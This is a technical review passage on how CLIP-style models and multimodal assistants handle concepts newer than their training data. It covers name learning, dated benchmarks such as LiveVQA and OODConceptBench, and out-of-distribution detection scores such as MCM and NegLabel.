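Name learning leaves accuracy on present concepts unchanged at 53.38% because it changes nothing that affects their scores, but this accuracy was measured with a list containing only present names. In practice the list also includes the new names, and the model can give one of them to a photograph of a present concept. Chen and colleagues report only the overall figure for the combined list, so we can't tell how much accuracy on present concepts falls. Anyone who adds a name this way should retest the present concepts with the new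 name in the list.

Much of the gain comes simply from having labelled images. A linear probe, which doesn't use the text encoder, did about as well as name learning in four of the nine domains. It is probably enough for a shop with a fixed catalogue. Name learning is more useful when people keep adding labels in words, since a linear probe only covers the classes it was trained on. The swapped captions also matter, since training the name vectors without them brought only a modest improvement in a test on animals.

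The clustering test is a fair guide to what name learning can achieve. In eight of the nine domains, accuracy after name learning was 7 to 17 points above the clustering accuracy of the absent concepts. It reached 90.85% for food but only 51.77% for animals, many of which were similar frogs, snails and lizards. For animals, a good part of the problem is the image encoder, which name learning cannot fix.

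Pokémon is the exception, with linear-probe accuracy 42 points above its clustering accuracy. Its images include game screenshots, trading cards, figurines and illustrations, so the clusters may partly reflect the type of picture. A poor clustering score is therefore a reason to try a linear probe before concluding that the encoder can't tell the concepts apart.

### The case against prompt tuning and adapters

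Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to train the name itself. Prompt tuning and adapters both leave the new name's vector where it started, and that could be very close to the vector of a known name. Suppose that

$$e_{\text{new}}=e_{\text{old}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\,v$$

where v has length 1, ε is a small number, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the text encoder, meaning that a change of size d in its input changes its output by at most Ld. The image embedding has length 1, so for any image x

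$$|\cos(x,\text{new})-\cos(x,\text{old})|\;\le\;|E_{\mathrm{text}}(\text{new})-E_{\mathrm{text}}(\text{old})|\;\le\;L\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{L}=\varepsilon$$

The two labels then get almost the same score for every image, and an adapter on the image side can't separate them. The paper states the result for log-probabilities but omits the multiplier s. With s = 100, the difference could be as large as 100ε, which is still tiny if ε is small enough.

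The argument shows that a bad starting point exists, but not that real names start there. "Xiaomi SU7" and "Porsche Taycan", for example, start from quite different pieces of text. CLIP-Adapter raised accuracy on absent concepts from 18.67% to 68.69%, so most of those names must have been distinguishable. The better reason to prefer name learning is its effect on accuracy for present concepts, which fell 15 points with CoOp and 7 with CLIP-Adapter.

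### Matching names to unlabelled pictures

Sometimes a team has a list of new names and a set of new images, but nobody has matched them. Chen and colleagues adapted name learning to this case and call it zero-shot name learning, because none of the new images has a label. The method still needs labelled images of familiar concepts and the number of new concepts. In their tests, they used 16 images of each new concept.

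The method first trains a small layer on top of the frozen image encoder. The layer learns what a category looks like from labelled images of familiar concepts, while a clustering loss sorts the new images into groups. The centre of each group is the average of its image embeddings. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs each group with a different name to maximise the total similarity between the centres and the name embeddings. Name learning then trains on these images, each labelled with the name assigned to its group.

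Pairing names with groups is the weak point, because it relies on the same poor name embeddings the method is meant to repair. Giving each name to only one group helps, since a few good matches narrow the choices for the rest. Average accuracy across the nine domains rose from about 19% to 35%. Accuracy on Pokémon rose from 15.5% to 62.7%, but accuracy on folk art rose only from 27.1% to 27.6%. The paper doesn't explain why Pokémon improved so much. Some of the names describe the creature (Fidough looks like a dog made of dough), which may have produced enough good matches to help with the rest.

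With four labelled images per concept, the average was 77.74%. If someone who knows the new concepts has an hour to spare, labelling a few images of each is a much better use of it than collecting more unlabelled ones.

### When both parts know the concept

Name learning helps when the name is the problem. In an assistant, the language model may have learned the name and the image encoder may recognise the thing, but the adapter that connects them (unrelated to CLIP-Adapter) may never have been trained on the pair. Gideoni and colleagues designed their experiment, in which an assistant described a pizza as a large, round pie, to isolate this fault.

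They chose 15 everyday concepts, all ImageNet categories, and trained three versions of the assistant, each without five of the concepts. To remove a concept, they deleted every image-text pair whose text contained its name or whose image CLIP scored as a likely match. This removed at most 9% of the data. Afterwards, the language model could still answer text questions about the missing concepts, such as what a zebra is and which horse-like animal has black and white stripes.

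Several further checks help explain the assistant's 21.5% detection rate, reported in the first section. A small CLIP-like model that matches images with texts dropped from 81.0% to 3.8%. More powerful adapters made little difference in the small captioning model, where the rate without the pairs was 1.2% for the simplest design and 2.2% for the most complex. Gideoni and colleagues also asked the larger assistant to name only the main object, in case it had mentioned a toothbrush just because bathrooms usually have one, and it still got 19.6%.

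Even 21.5% may be too high, because the filter probably missed some pairs. In an early run, it missed the spelling "tooth brush", which left about 20 pairs in the training data, and the assistant detected toothbrushes much more often. A stricter image filter also cut the overall detection rate by about half.

The toothbrush accident suggests that a couple of dozen captioned pictures can restore much of a missing link between image and name when the model's image and language components both already represent the concept. It was not a controlled test, but the result is consistent with the gains from name learning with four images. Users of a closed assistant can't train the adapter, but they can put labelled pictures in the prompt, which a later section covers.

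Gideoni and colleagues trace the failure to a difference in how images and texts are arranged. Let v_i be the image embedding of concept i and w_i its text embedding. A linear adapter that sends every v_i to the matching w_i exists exactly when, for every choice of numbers a_i,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

Suppose the image embedding of a zebra equals that of a horse plus that of stripes. If the same sum holds for the text embeddings, an adapter trained only on horses and stripes will map a zebra image to the text embedding of "zebra". Otherwise, it will map the image somewhere else, and only training on zebra images paired with their name can correct it.

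They give two kinds of evidence that such relations often fail to carry over. In COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, two city scenes have an image similarity of 0.96 but a caption similarity of 0.44. Gaps of more than 0.4 occur in about 2% of cases. They also tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", which should hold as sums of embeddings. The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every image model.

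This evidence is suggestive at best, so the explanation is much less well supported than the result of the deletion experiment. A rate of 2% is low, and the analogies come from a test for text models that includes many countries and abstract words that are hard to photograph. Relations between real embeddings also hold only approximately, so the theorem can't prove that no adapter would work. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that better alignment removes the failures.

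It is also a severe test, because the image encoder had never been trained with text. Many assistants use an encoder from CLIP or a similar model, which has learned to place images of everyday things near their names. These encoders lack that advantage for concepts newer than their training data.

### Multi-agent cooperative learning

Xu, Wagner and Boiten (2026), in *From Seen to Unseen*, add components to name learning and call the result multi-agent cooperative learning. The first section referred to this paper by its other title, *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts*. Its "agents" are four parts of one trainable system, not separate assistants. One learns the name vectors and swaps captions, as in Chen and colleagues' method. Another estimates how difficult each image is and selects how to process it. A coordinator sets the balance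 between two losses and adjusts the softmax.

The remaining part mixes information from images into the text embedding t of a name:

$$\tilde t=\lambda\,t+(1-\lambda)\,G([t;c])$$

Here c is a summary of image embeddings, G is a small network, and λ sets how much of the original embedding remains. Using the images is reasonable because they are the best information available about a new concept. But if c summarises the current batch, the result for one photograph can depend on which others the system processes with it. Adineera and Kim (2026) describe a nearly identical design in *Seeing Before Naming* and advise keeping the batches the same when comparing methods.

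The reported gains over name learning are small. With 16 labelled images per concept, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 45.1% on insects and spiders, from 95.2% to 96.4% on landmarks, from 90.8% to 93.5% on flowers, and from 59.5% to 61.2% on textures. With unlabelled images, the average gain over 14 domains was about 1.5 points, and accuracy on textures fell slightly. Xu and colleagues ran each few-shot experiment with three random seeds but don't report how much the results varied, so some of these differences could be noise.

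The test set also raises doubts. Nine of its domains match LAION-Beyond, but it includes textures and pets as concepts unknown to the model, even though words like "striped" are common in captions. OpenCLIP scores only 18.5% on pets in this test, while Radford and colleagues reported more than 80% for CLIP on the standard set of cat and dog breeds. Either the pets in this test are unusual or something is wrong with the baseline.

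The results of the ablation experiment, which removes one part at a time, are inconsistent. Across the five domains in the table, removing the image part lowers accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, but the table reports an average of 3.7. Seven of the eight averages overstate the loss in this way. The text also reports a loss of 3.8 points on animals, while the table shows 1.8.

Two later papers do not independently confirm Xu and colleagues' results. *Bridging the Semantic Chasm* (Christoforos, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same four-part design in different words. In its table for unlabelled images, every score for an older method is exactly 0.2 points higher than in Xu and colleagues' table, and every score for the new method is exactly 0.3 points higher. Separate experiments would not produce such uniform differences across all 56 entries. Adineera and Kim repeat the few-shot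 scores of Christoforos and colleagues. They add a useful warning that "novel" in their paper means new to the task, and that only checking the training data could show that a concept was absent from it.

The three papers therefore provide at most one set of measurements. Even if those measurements are right, adding labelled images is a simpler way to get the same improvement. In Xu and colleagues' table, going from four to eight labelled images per concept improves plain name learning by 2.2 to 4.4 points, while their additions improve it by 0.6 to 2.8 points with four images.

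## Testing a model on material newer than its training data

The tests in the previous section show where recognition fails, but most of the concepts in them are old. Measuring how well a model recognizes newer concepts requires a dated test, a set of questions about things that appeared after the training cutoff. The main difficulty is that photographs taken after the cutoff often show things that existed before it.

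### Building the test

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced LiveVQA, a test set with images from recent news, videos and research papers. In one item, the model has to say where a photographed celebration is taking place. The answer is Augusta National, a golf club that opened in the 1930s, so a model with a cutoff long before the celebration could answer correctly. A car launched last month or a building finished last year makes a better item. Published cutoffs can also be several months off in either direction, so it is safer to leave a gap between the cutoff and the oldest item.

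The test also needs control items, which are older things of the same kind, such as the Porsche Taycan for the Xiaomi SU7. Without them, a better model can look like a better-informed one. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* found that recognition scores rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for each year of later cutoff in every group of names it tested. That included groups with people like the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who was well known long before any of the cutoffs. To remove this general improvement, subtract the gain on the controls:

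$$\text{gain from newer data}\approx(N_{\text{late}}-N_{\text{early}})-(C_{\text{late}}-C_{\text{early}})$$

N is accuracy on the new things, C is accuracy on the controls, and the subscripts show whether the model has a late or early training cutoff. If accuracy rises from 20% to 45% on new cars and from 60% to 70% on old ones (invented numbers), subtracting the 10-point gain on old cars from the 25-point gain on new ones leaves about 15 points that come from newer data.

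A simpler method is to compare one model's scores on material from before and after its cutoff. *LiveClin* (2026), a test built from clinical cases, reports that GPT-5 scored up to 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points less on later ones. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) sampled school examination papers from two periods in the same way, and all five models did better on the older papers, by 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B. But school examinations rarely cover new concepts, so the models may instead have memorised some of the older questions, or the newer papers may be harder. Testing a model whose training data covers both periods would help to settle this, because its score should drop only if the newer papers are harder.

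Each question should also be impossible to answer without its picture. The blank-image check described earlier works well as a filter for this, and *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* applied it before any other test. Readable text in the picture causes a similar problem, because a photograph of the SU7 with its badge in view mostly tests whether the model can read.

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) took more care over this than most in *WorldVQA*. Their 3,500 questions ask only for the name of the thing shown, and they excluded pictures with labels, watermarks or overlaid text. They also discarded any picture nearly identical to one in LAION or Common Crawl, two large web collections. In a dated test, such a match also suggests that the thing shown isn't new, because a photograph that was online before the cutoff can't show something that appeared later.

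A test works best when it asks for a thing's name and for facts about it in separate questions. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* did this by pairing 1,257 factual questions from one older test set with questions that ask only what the picture shows. The answer has to be specific, because otherwise a model could score well with vague answers. Zhou and colleagues count "dog" as wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise, for example. They also left people out of their overall scores because commercial assistants often refuse to identify faces, whether or not the model can recognize the person. A dated test should therefore count refusals separately from wrong names.

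Having a language model write or reword the questions saves a lot of work, but it can change the result. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword text questions about dated news events while keeping the answer options the same. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 7.59 points lower on events after its cutoff than on earlier events; with the new wording, it was 4.99 points lower. GPT-4's accuracy was 1.04 points lower on the later events with the original wording but 2.81 points higher with the new wording. It is therefore worth having people write at least some of the questions, to check that both kinds give the same result.

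Developers keep retraining their models, so any test of new material eventually expires. *Position* (2026) describes how LiveBench, a test for language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, which leaves enough overlap to compare one version with the next. *MMBench-Live* (2026) automates the updates for questions about images, at about $30 and one to two hours per update. Expired items are still useful as controls. TiC-CLIP's yearly test sets, which a later section covers, serve a similar purpose for contrastive models. None of these tests checks for old facts that have since changed, but V-DyKnow, covered in the same section, does.

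### LiveVQA

LiveVQA contains 28,488 images and 107,143 questions, drawn from material published between April 2024 and May 2025. The images come from news sites such as CNN and the BBC (7,579), YouTube (11,948) and research papers (8,961). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote most of the questions and did most of the selection, removing images only loosely connected to the story and discarding unsuitable questions. Four of the researchers checked samples of its work.

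Level 1 questions ask for the name of a place, person, organisation, object or event, or for the title or first author of a research paper. Filtering removed 26.7% of Level 1 questions, mainly because the answers were too generic ("city") or the news item was too short. Level 2 questions can't be answered from the picture alone. One example on the project website for *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* shows a monument in Parliament Square in London. The Level 1 question asks for the location, and the Level 2 question asks why the Home Secretary extended legal protection to it.

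Fu and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 answer each Level 2 question with the source article available, and dropped the 13.0% it got wrong. This filter removes questions with no clear answer but not those that are too simple. In another example on the website, the questions at both levels ask which event the picture shows, and the answer to both is the Venice Film Festival.

For the evaluation, Fu and colleagues chose 1,500 images with one question at each level. They kept only questions that a person could answer within ten minutes using a web browser and reverse image search, which finds web pages containing a given picture. They also removed any question that half of a pool of four models answered correctly. The pool was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

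The paper describes the evaluation as covering 17 models, but its table has 17 rows for 13 different models, some of which appear both with and without search. The scores are percentages of open-ended questions answered correctly:

| Model | Search | Published cutoff | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | June 2024 | 16.5 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | June 2024 | 14.8 | 4.0 |
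| GPT-4.1-nano | None | June 2024 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | January 2025 | 15.0 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | January 2025 | 15.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | August 2024 | 12.8 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | October 2024 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | Unknown | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | None | Unknown | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | Unknown | 7.3 | 2.9 |
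| Llama 4 Scout | None | August 2024 | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | August 2024 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Text | June 2024 | 15.6 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | January 2025 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Text | October 2024 | 13.7 | 3.5 |
| o3 | Built-in image search | June 2024 | 23.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Text and image (MM-Search) | June 2024 | 33.4 | 30.4 |

These scores are very low, in good part because of how the questions were chosen. Fu and colleagues removed questions that several models could answer, and for Level 2 they asked GPT-4.1 for questions with "near-zero AI success probability". The research papers also pull down the Level 1 averages, and recognising a paper's first author from a diagram is an odd test of visual knowledge. No model without search scored above 1.0% on the papers, while GPT-4.1 scored 27.0% on news.

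The removal rule also makes the models harder to compare, because it lowers the scores of the four models in the pool more than the others' scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was in the pool, scored below the 7B version, which was not. Fu and colleagues suggest that differences in training data explain this gap, but the removal rule may account for some of it.

The table can't show how much the cutoffs matter, because each score covers the whole period from April 2024 to May 2025 and the paper doesn't split the questions at each model's cutoff. Part of that period falls before Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff, though it may account for few of the questions. Fu and colleagues had great trouble collecting news and videos more than two months old, so most items probably date from spring 2025. GPT-4.1, whose cutoff is seven months earlier than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, still scored slightly higher.

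On news images, GPT-4.1 named 50.7% of organisations and 38.8% of places, but only 15.2% of events. No model without search named more than 19% of the events. Nearly all events in the news are new, unlike most organisations and places. But newness probably explains only part of the gap, because event names are also harder to get exactly right (one answer is "2024 Turkish local election opposition victory celebrations"). Gemini 2.5 Pro named 46.4% of people and GPT-4.1 named 6.3%, but these scores seem to mostly reflect company policy.

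The models often declined to answer. GPT-4.1 declined 52.4% of the questions and answered 31.6% incorrectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined the most, at 64.2%, but about 60% of the answers it did give were wrong. Gemma 3 declined only 24.0% and gave wrong answers to 63.6% of all questions. When asked how confident they were, all the models gave figures well above their actual accuracy.

Fu and colleagues also combine these counts into an F-score. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions declined,

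$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

They warn that the F-score rewards guessing when a model is more than 50% sure. In fact, answering a question instead of declining it raises a model's expected F-score whenever the chance of being right is more than half its current F-score. GPT-4.1's F-score is 21.7%, so any guess with a better than 11% chance of being right would raise it. The share of wrong answers is a better guide for a system that should say when it doesn't recognise something.

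### Search and further training on LiveVQA

With text-only web search, Level 1 accuracy fell slightly for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 15.3% to 9.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is probably because a model has to describe the picture in words before it can search. A description like "silver electric sedan" matches hundreds of cars, and a model that mistakes the SU7 for a Porsche will search for the wrong car.

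Searching with the picture avoids this problem. GPT-4.1 used MM-Search, a framework that combines image and text search, and its accuracy doubled at Level 1 and rose about tenfold at Level 2. The paper describes the benefit of such tools as an average improvement of 327%. It doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches the averages of GPT-4.1's two levels:

$$\frac{(33.4+30.4)/2}{(16.5+3.0)/2}=\frac{31.9}{9.75}\approx 3.27$$

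If so, accuracy became 3.27 times as high, a gain of 227%, and the average covers the two levels of a single model. The 3.0 also looks like a mistake, since GPT-4.1's Level 2 scores on news, videos and papers (5.2, 7.2 and 0.2) average 4.2. With that correction, the gain is about 208%. The gain is still large, but the questions favour it, because Fu and colleagues kept only those that a person could answer with the help of reverse image search.

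They also tried to add the new knowledge by fine-tuning two smaller models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and did not train the image encoder. Training on multiple-choice questions with short answers worked best, and accuracy was still rising in the second pass through the data. With plain questions and answers, or answers with added reasoning, accuracy stopped improving almost immediately. Larger LoRA matrices gave an average gain of 5.4 points.

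However, the 1,500 questions that measured this learning were reworded from the training set, and all were multiple-choice. The results show that the models could recall what they had just learned, in the format that one group had practised, but not whether they could recognise the same person or building in a different photograph. Accuracy on MMStar, a general test of multimodal ability, fell from 65.80% to 58.16% after training on plain answers, although scores on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, rose by 4.2 points.

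A follow-up, *Worldwide LiveVQA*, supports the doubt about recall. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected new material in ten languages from August to December 2025. Training on it improved recall, but the gains were fragile when they reworded the questions or rotated or flipped the pictures. Models without search scored close to random, and accuracy with search was nearly twice as high in English as in the other languages. An English-only test may therefore greatly overstate how well a search system works for many of its users.

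Both sets now predate the newest models' training cutoffs, several of which fall in 2026. Old and new LiveVQA scores are also hard to compare. *Search-RSI* (2026) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.3% on LiveVQA without search, compared with 15.3% and 2.7% for the two levels in the original paper. The most likely explanation is a different selection of questions or way of grading. A fair comparison of systems on LiveVQA would use the same questions and grader for all of them.

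### OODConceptBench and its threshold

LiveVQA tests assistants, which can answer in words or decline. Contrastive models only produce similarity scores, so the tester has to choose which scores count as recognition. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each model. Its test set, OODConceptBench, has 560 concept phrases, 80 in each of seven categories. The category closest to this report's subject is "time-lagged" concepts, which are those affected by change over time. The other six cover fictional things, cultural blind spots, fine detail, unusual surroundings, unusual viewpoints, and pictures in which the text conflicts with the image.

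The images come from web searches and image generators. Luo and colleagues used ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, to remove those that looked too much like common ImageNet categories or a set of rarer ones, which left 30,752 images in the full set. The harder set contains the 14,285 of these whose cosine similarity with the concept they depict was below 0.3031 under the same model.

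The threshold for each model comes from 2,000 background images, 500 each from four older collections (handwritten digits, two sets of small photographs of everyday things, and pets). The steps are:

1. Compute the cosine between each background image and all 553 phrases that have at least one picture in the full set, and keep the highest value.
2. Sort the 2,000 values from lowest to highest.
3. Take value number k as the threshold, where

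$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil=\lceil 2001\times 0.95\rceil=\lceil 1900.95\rceil=1901$$

Here n is the number of background images and α is the error rate, set at 5%. The highest value for a new background image from the same mix is equally likely to fall in any of the 2,001 places in the sorted list. It exceeds the threshold only if it falls in the top 100, so the chance is 100/2001, or just under 5%. The guarantee covers images like those in the mix, such as digits and pets, and may not hold for other kinds of photograph.

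To see how one decision works, suppose someone added "a photo of Xiaomi SU7" to the phrases and tested OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, whose threshold is 0.2951. Suppose also that the image embedding has length 10, the text embedding has length 8, and their dot product is 23.2 (all three numbers are invented). The cosine is

$$\frac{23.2}{10\times 8}=0.290$$

The cosine is below the threshold of 0.2951, so the model fails to recognise the car. With a dot product of 24, the cosine would be 0.300 and the model would pass. Each model needs its own threshold because similarity scores are on different scales for different models. The thresholds range from about 0.10 for one version of Google's SigLIP to 0.58 for a small research model.

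This test measures whether a name fits the picture without comparing it with other names. If the photograph has a cosine of 0.300 with "Xiaomi SU7" and 0.330 with "Porsche Taycan", the model passes, although in zero-shot classification it would call the car a Porsche. With cosines of 0.290 and 0.250, it would choose the right name but fail the test. A model can therefore score high on OODConceptBench and still mistake new concepts for older ones, which a test on newer material should catch. Luo and colleagues could check for this mistake by reporting how often the correct phrase scores highest among similar ones.

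They also use "OOD" differently from both meanings in the first section. They call a concept OOD for a model if the similarity score doesn't exceed the threshold. Because this defines OOD by the model's failure, the results can't show that unfamiliarity caused the failure.

### Scores by release year

Luo and colleagues tested 37 contrastive models released between 2021 and 2025. The table gives the average percentage of images that passed:

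| Release year | Number and type of models | Full set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5, all OpenAI CLIP | 61.6 | 22.8 |
| 2022 | 9, OpenCLIP and ConvNeXt | 73.6 | 48.4 |
| 2023 | 16, from several families | 62.9 | 41.1 |
| 2024 | 3, all DFN | 74.6 | 51.4 |
| 2025 | 4, all SigLIP 2 | 72.5 | 52.4 |

They conclude that later models don't necessarily recognise more. That is true, but the rises and falls in the yearly averages depend heavily on which models are in each group. The 2023 group includes two weak models, from a project that compared training sets of different sizes, which scored 0.5% and 10.6% on the harder test set. Without them, the 2023 average would be 46.2%.

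The 2021 score is low partly because of how Luo and colleagues chose the harder set. Every image in it has a cosine below 0.3031 under ViT-B/32, and that model's threshold is 0.2949. The model can therefore pass only images in the narrow range between those two values, and it passed 15.0% of the set. Two other entries in the 2021 group are versions of ViT-B/32. The two ViT-B/16 entries average 36.6%, which may be a fairer baseline for comparison with later years.

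Selecting images with low similarity to their concept's name also tends to collect wrong ones. If a web search for a new phone returns a picture of an older phone, that picture will probably have low similarity to the new phone's name and end up in the harder set. Luo and colleagues removed corrupted files by hand but left ordinary search errors for the filters to remove. However, the last filter keeps the poorest matches, so it tends to keep these errors. Web images make up 47.5% of the full set and 62.3% of the harder one. This increase is consistent with many of them being mislabelled, but real photographs may also be harder than generated ones.

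This weakens one of the paper's main findings, that all 37 models did worse on the harder set. A mislabelled picture would get a low score from every model, so the result doesn't show that the concepts are difficult. Checking a few hundred images from the harder set by hand would show how serious the problem is.

Generated images, which make up just over half of the full set and 38% of the harder set, can be unreliable when the concept is newer than the generator's own training data. The generator will probably draw something older, and a contrastive model is then correct to reject the image.

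Release year is also a poor substitute for training cutoff. SigLIP 2 came out in 2025, but its developers trained it on WebLI, a dataset Google first described in 2022, so the model may have learned little about anything that appeared in the three years before its release.

The time-lagged category gives some evidence that newer data helps, if the other six categories are used as controls. On the full set, which was not put through the last filter, the average for time-lagged concepts rose from 30.4% in the 2021 group to 54.2% in the 2025 group, a gain of 23.8 points. The other categories gained 7.4 points on average, so newer data may account for the remaining 16 points or so. However, SigLIP 2 also differs from CLIP in its training method and the size of its training set, and these differences may help some categories more than others. A cleaner comparison would use two models with the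 same design and training method, trained on data collected a few years apart.

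## Flagging unfamiliar images in a running classifier

Unlike a dated test, a classifier in daily use has no correct answers to check against, and some of the photographs it receives show things missing from its list of labels. A contrastive model such as CLIP gives each of these photographs the best-fitting label anyway. An out-of-distribution detector adds the option "none of these". It computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. Images at or above the threshold keep their labels, and the others go to a person or a slower system.

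Detectors for CLIP define "out-of-distribution" by the classifier's list of labels. An image is "known" if its correct label is on the list and "unknown" if it isn't, regardless of what the model learned in training.

### Choosing a threshold and judging a detector

An operator can set the threshold with known images alone. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, follow the usual convention and choose it so that 95% of known images pass. With 1,000 known photographs, that means sorting their scores from lowest to highest and taking the 51st. (OODConceptBench does the reverse and sets its thresholds with unrelated background images.)

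The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unknown images that pass this threshold λ:

$$\text{FPR95}=P\big(S(x_{\text{unknown}})\ge\lambda\big),\quad\text{where}\quad P\big(S(x_{\text{known}})\ge\lambda\big)=0.95$$

"Positive" means known, so a false positive is an unknown image that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts 254 of 1,000 unknown images, FPR95 is 25.4%.

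The other standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the probability that a known image scores higher than an unknown one. Suppose three known images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

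Neither number measures what share of flags will be right, because that depends on how rare unknown images are. Suppose a classifier processes 10,000 photographs a day and 100 of them are unknown. With an FPR95 of 25.4%, the detector catches about 75 of the 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 known photographs, or 495, so only 13% of its flags are right. Cutting FPR95 to 10% raises that share only to 15%, because the 495 false alarms remain. An operator with few reviewers may prefer a threshold that 99% of known images pass, though it misses more unknown ones.

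### Two scores

Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which is the largest softmax value over the K known labels:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i\frac{e^{\cos(x,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\cos(x,j)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ is the inverse of the multiplier s in zero-shot classification, so CLIP's usual multiplier of 100 corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. Ming and colleagues use 1 instead, and the choice matters. At 0.01, the score depends mostly on how far the best label is ahead of the second best. At 1, it is close to

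$$\frac{1}{K}\,e^{\max_i\cos(x,i)\,-\,\text{mean}_j\cos(x,j)}$$

so it depends on how far the best label is above the average one. A photograph of a husky may match "husky" and "malamute" equally well. At 0.01 the two labels split the probability and the score drops to about 0.5, although the dog is on the list. At 1 the tie makes almost no difference. A list of a thousand labels contains many such near-twins, so 1 is probably the better choice for MCM.

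In the standard test, ImageNet's 1,000 categories are the known labels, and the unknown images come from four other collections: iNaturalist (wild species), SUN and Places (scenes) and Textures. With a softmax temperature of 1, MCM has an average FPR95 of 42.74%, compared with 69.08% for the highest cosine similarity alone.

Ming and colleagues also prove that the softmax can't increase the false-positive rate if the temperature is above a certain bound, under an assumption about how evenly unknown images match the labels. For one test with 100 labels, they estimate the bound at 0.65, using a threshold of about 0.011 that they read off a chart. But the formula divides by Kλ − 1, where K is the number of labels and λ is the threshold. That divisor is only 0.1 here, so a small error in reading the chart changes the bound a lot. With a threshold of 0.0106, the bound would be 1.05 and the proof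 would no longer cover a temperature of 1, so the measured improvement is much better evidence for the softmax than the proof is.

MCM has only the known labels to work with. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add M unrelated words to the list. Their score, NegLabel, is the share of the softmax total that stays on the known labels:

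$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\cos(x,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\cos(x,i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(x,j^-)/\tau}}$$

Here j⁻ stands for the added words, and τ is 0.01. Because the numerator sums over all the known labels, a tie between "husky" and "malamute" doesn't lower the score. NegLabel therefore works better than MCM when known things appear in unusual forms. Using drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories as the known images, Peng and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 76.72% for MCM and 20.63% for NegLabel.

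### Three images

The table applies both scores to three images at a temperature of 0.01. The similarities are invented.

| Image | Similarity to known labels | Similarity to added labels | MCM | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known object | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.9996 | 0.9998 |
| New object | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.062 |
| New car that resembles a known one | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.9996 | 0.998 |

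For the new object, dividing every term by e²⁴ gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}+e^{-2}}=\frac{1}{1.503}=0.665,\qquad S_{\text{NegLabel}}=\frac{1.503}{1.503+e^{3}+e^{1}}=0.062$$

With a threshold of 0.9, both detectors flag the new object and accept the new car. MCM gives the car the same score as the known object, so no threshold can separate them. This is also true at a temperature of 1, where both score 0.354 and the new object scores 0.337. NegLabel scores the car slightly lower than the known object, but separating them would require a threshold between 0.998 and 0.9998, which would probably reject many ordinary photographs.

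If "Porsche Taycan" is on the list of known labels and matches the photograph of the SU7 at 0.30, the detector treats the match as evidence that the car is known. An added label lowers the score only if it fits the photograph about as well as "Porsche Taycan" does. Even "Xiaomi SU7" may not fit that well, because CLIP never learned what the name refers to. If learning the name from a few pictures raised its similarity to 0.31, the NegLabel score would drop to 0.27, but at that point the operator might as well add the name to the known labels.

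### Where the added labels come from

NegLabel chooses its words before the classifier starts running:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database.
2. Compare the text embedding of each word with those of all the known labels.
3. Keep the 10,000 words that are least similar to the known labels. To stop one odd label from ruling out good words, the comparison ignores each word's closest 5% of labels.
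4. Split the words into 100 groups, compute the score with each group separately, and average the results.

The groups limit how much a chance match can lower the score. Suppose one added word fits a known photograph as well as the correct label does. In a single large sum, this match would cut the score to about 0.5. With 100 groups, it halves the score in only one group, so the average across groups stays near 0.995.

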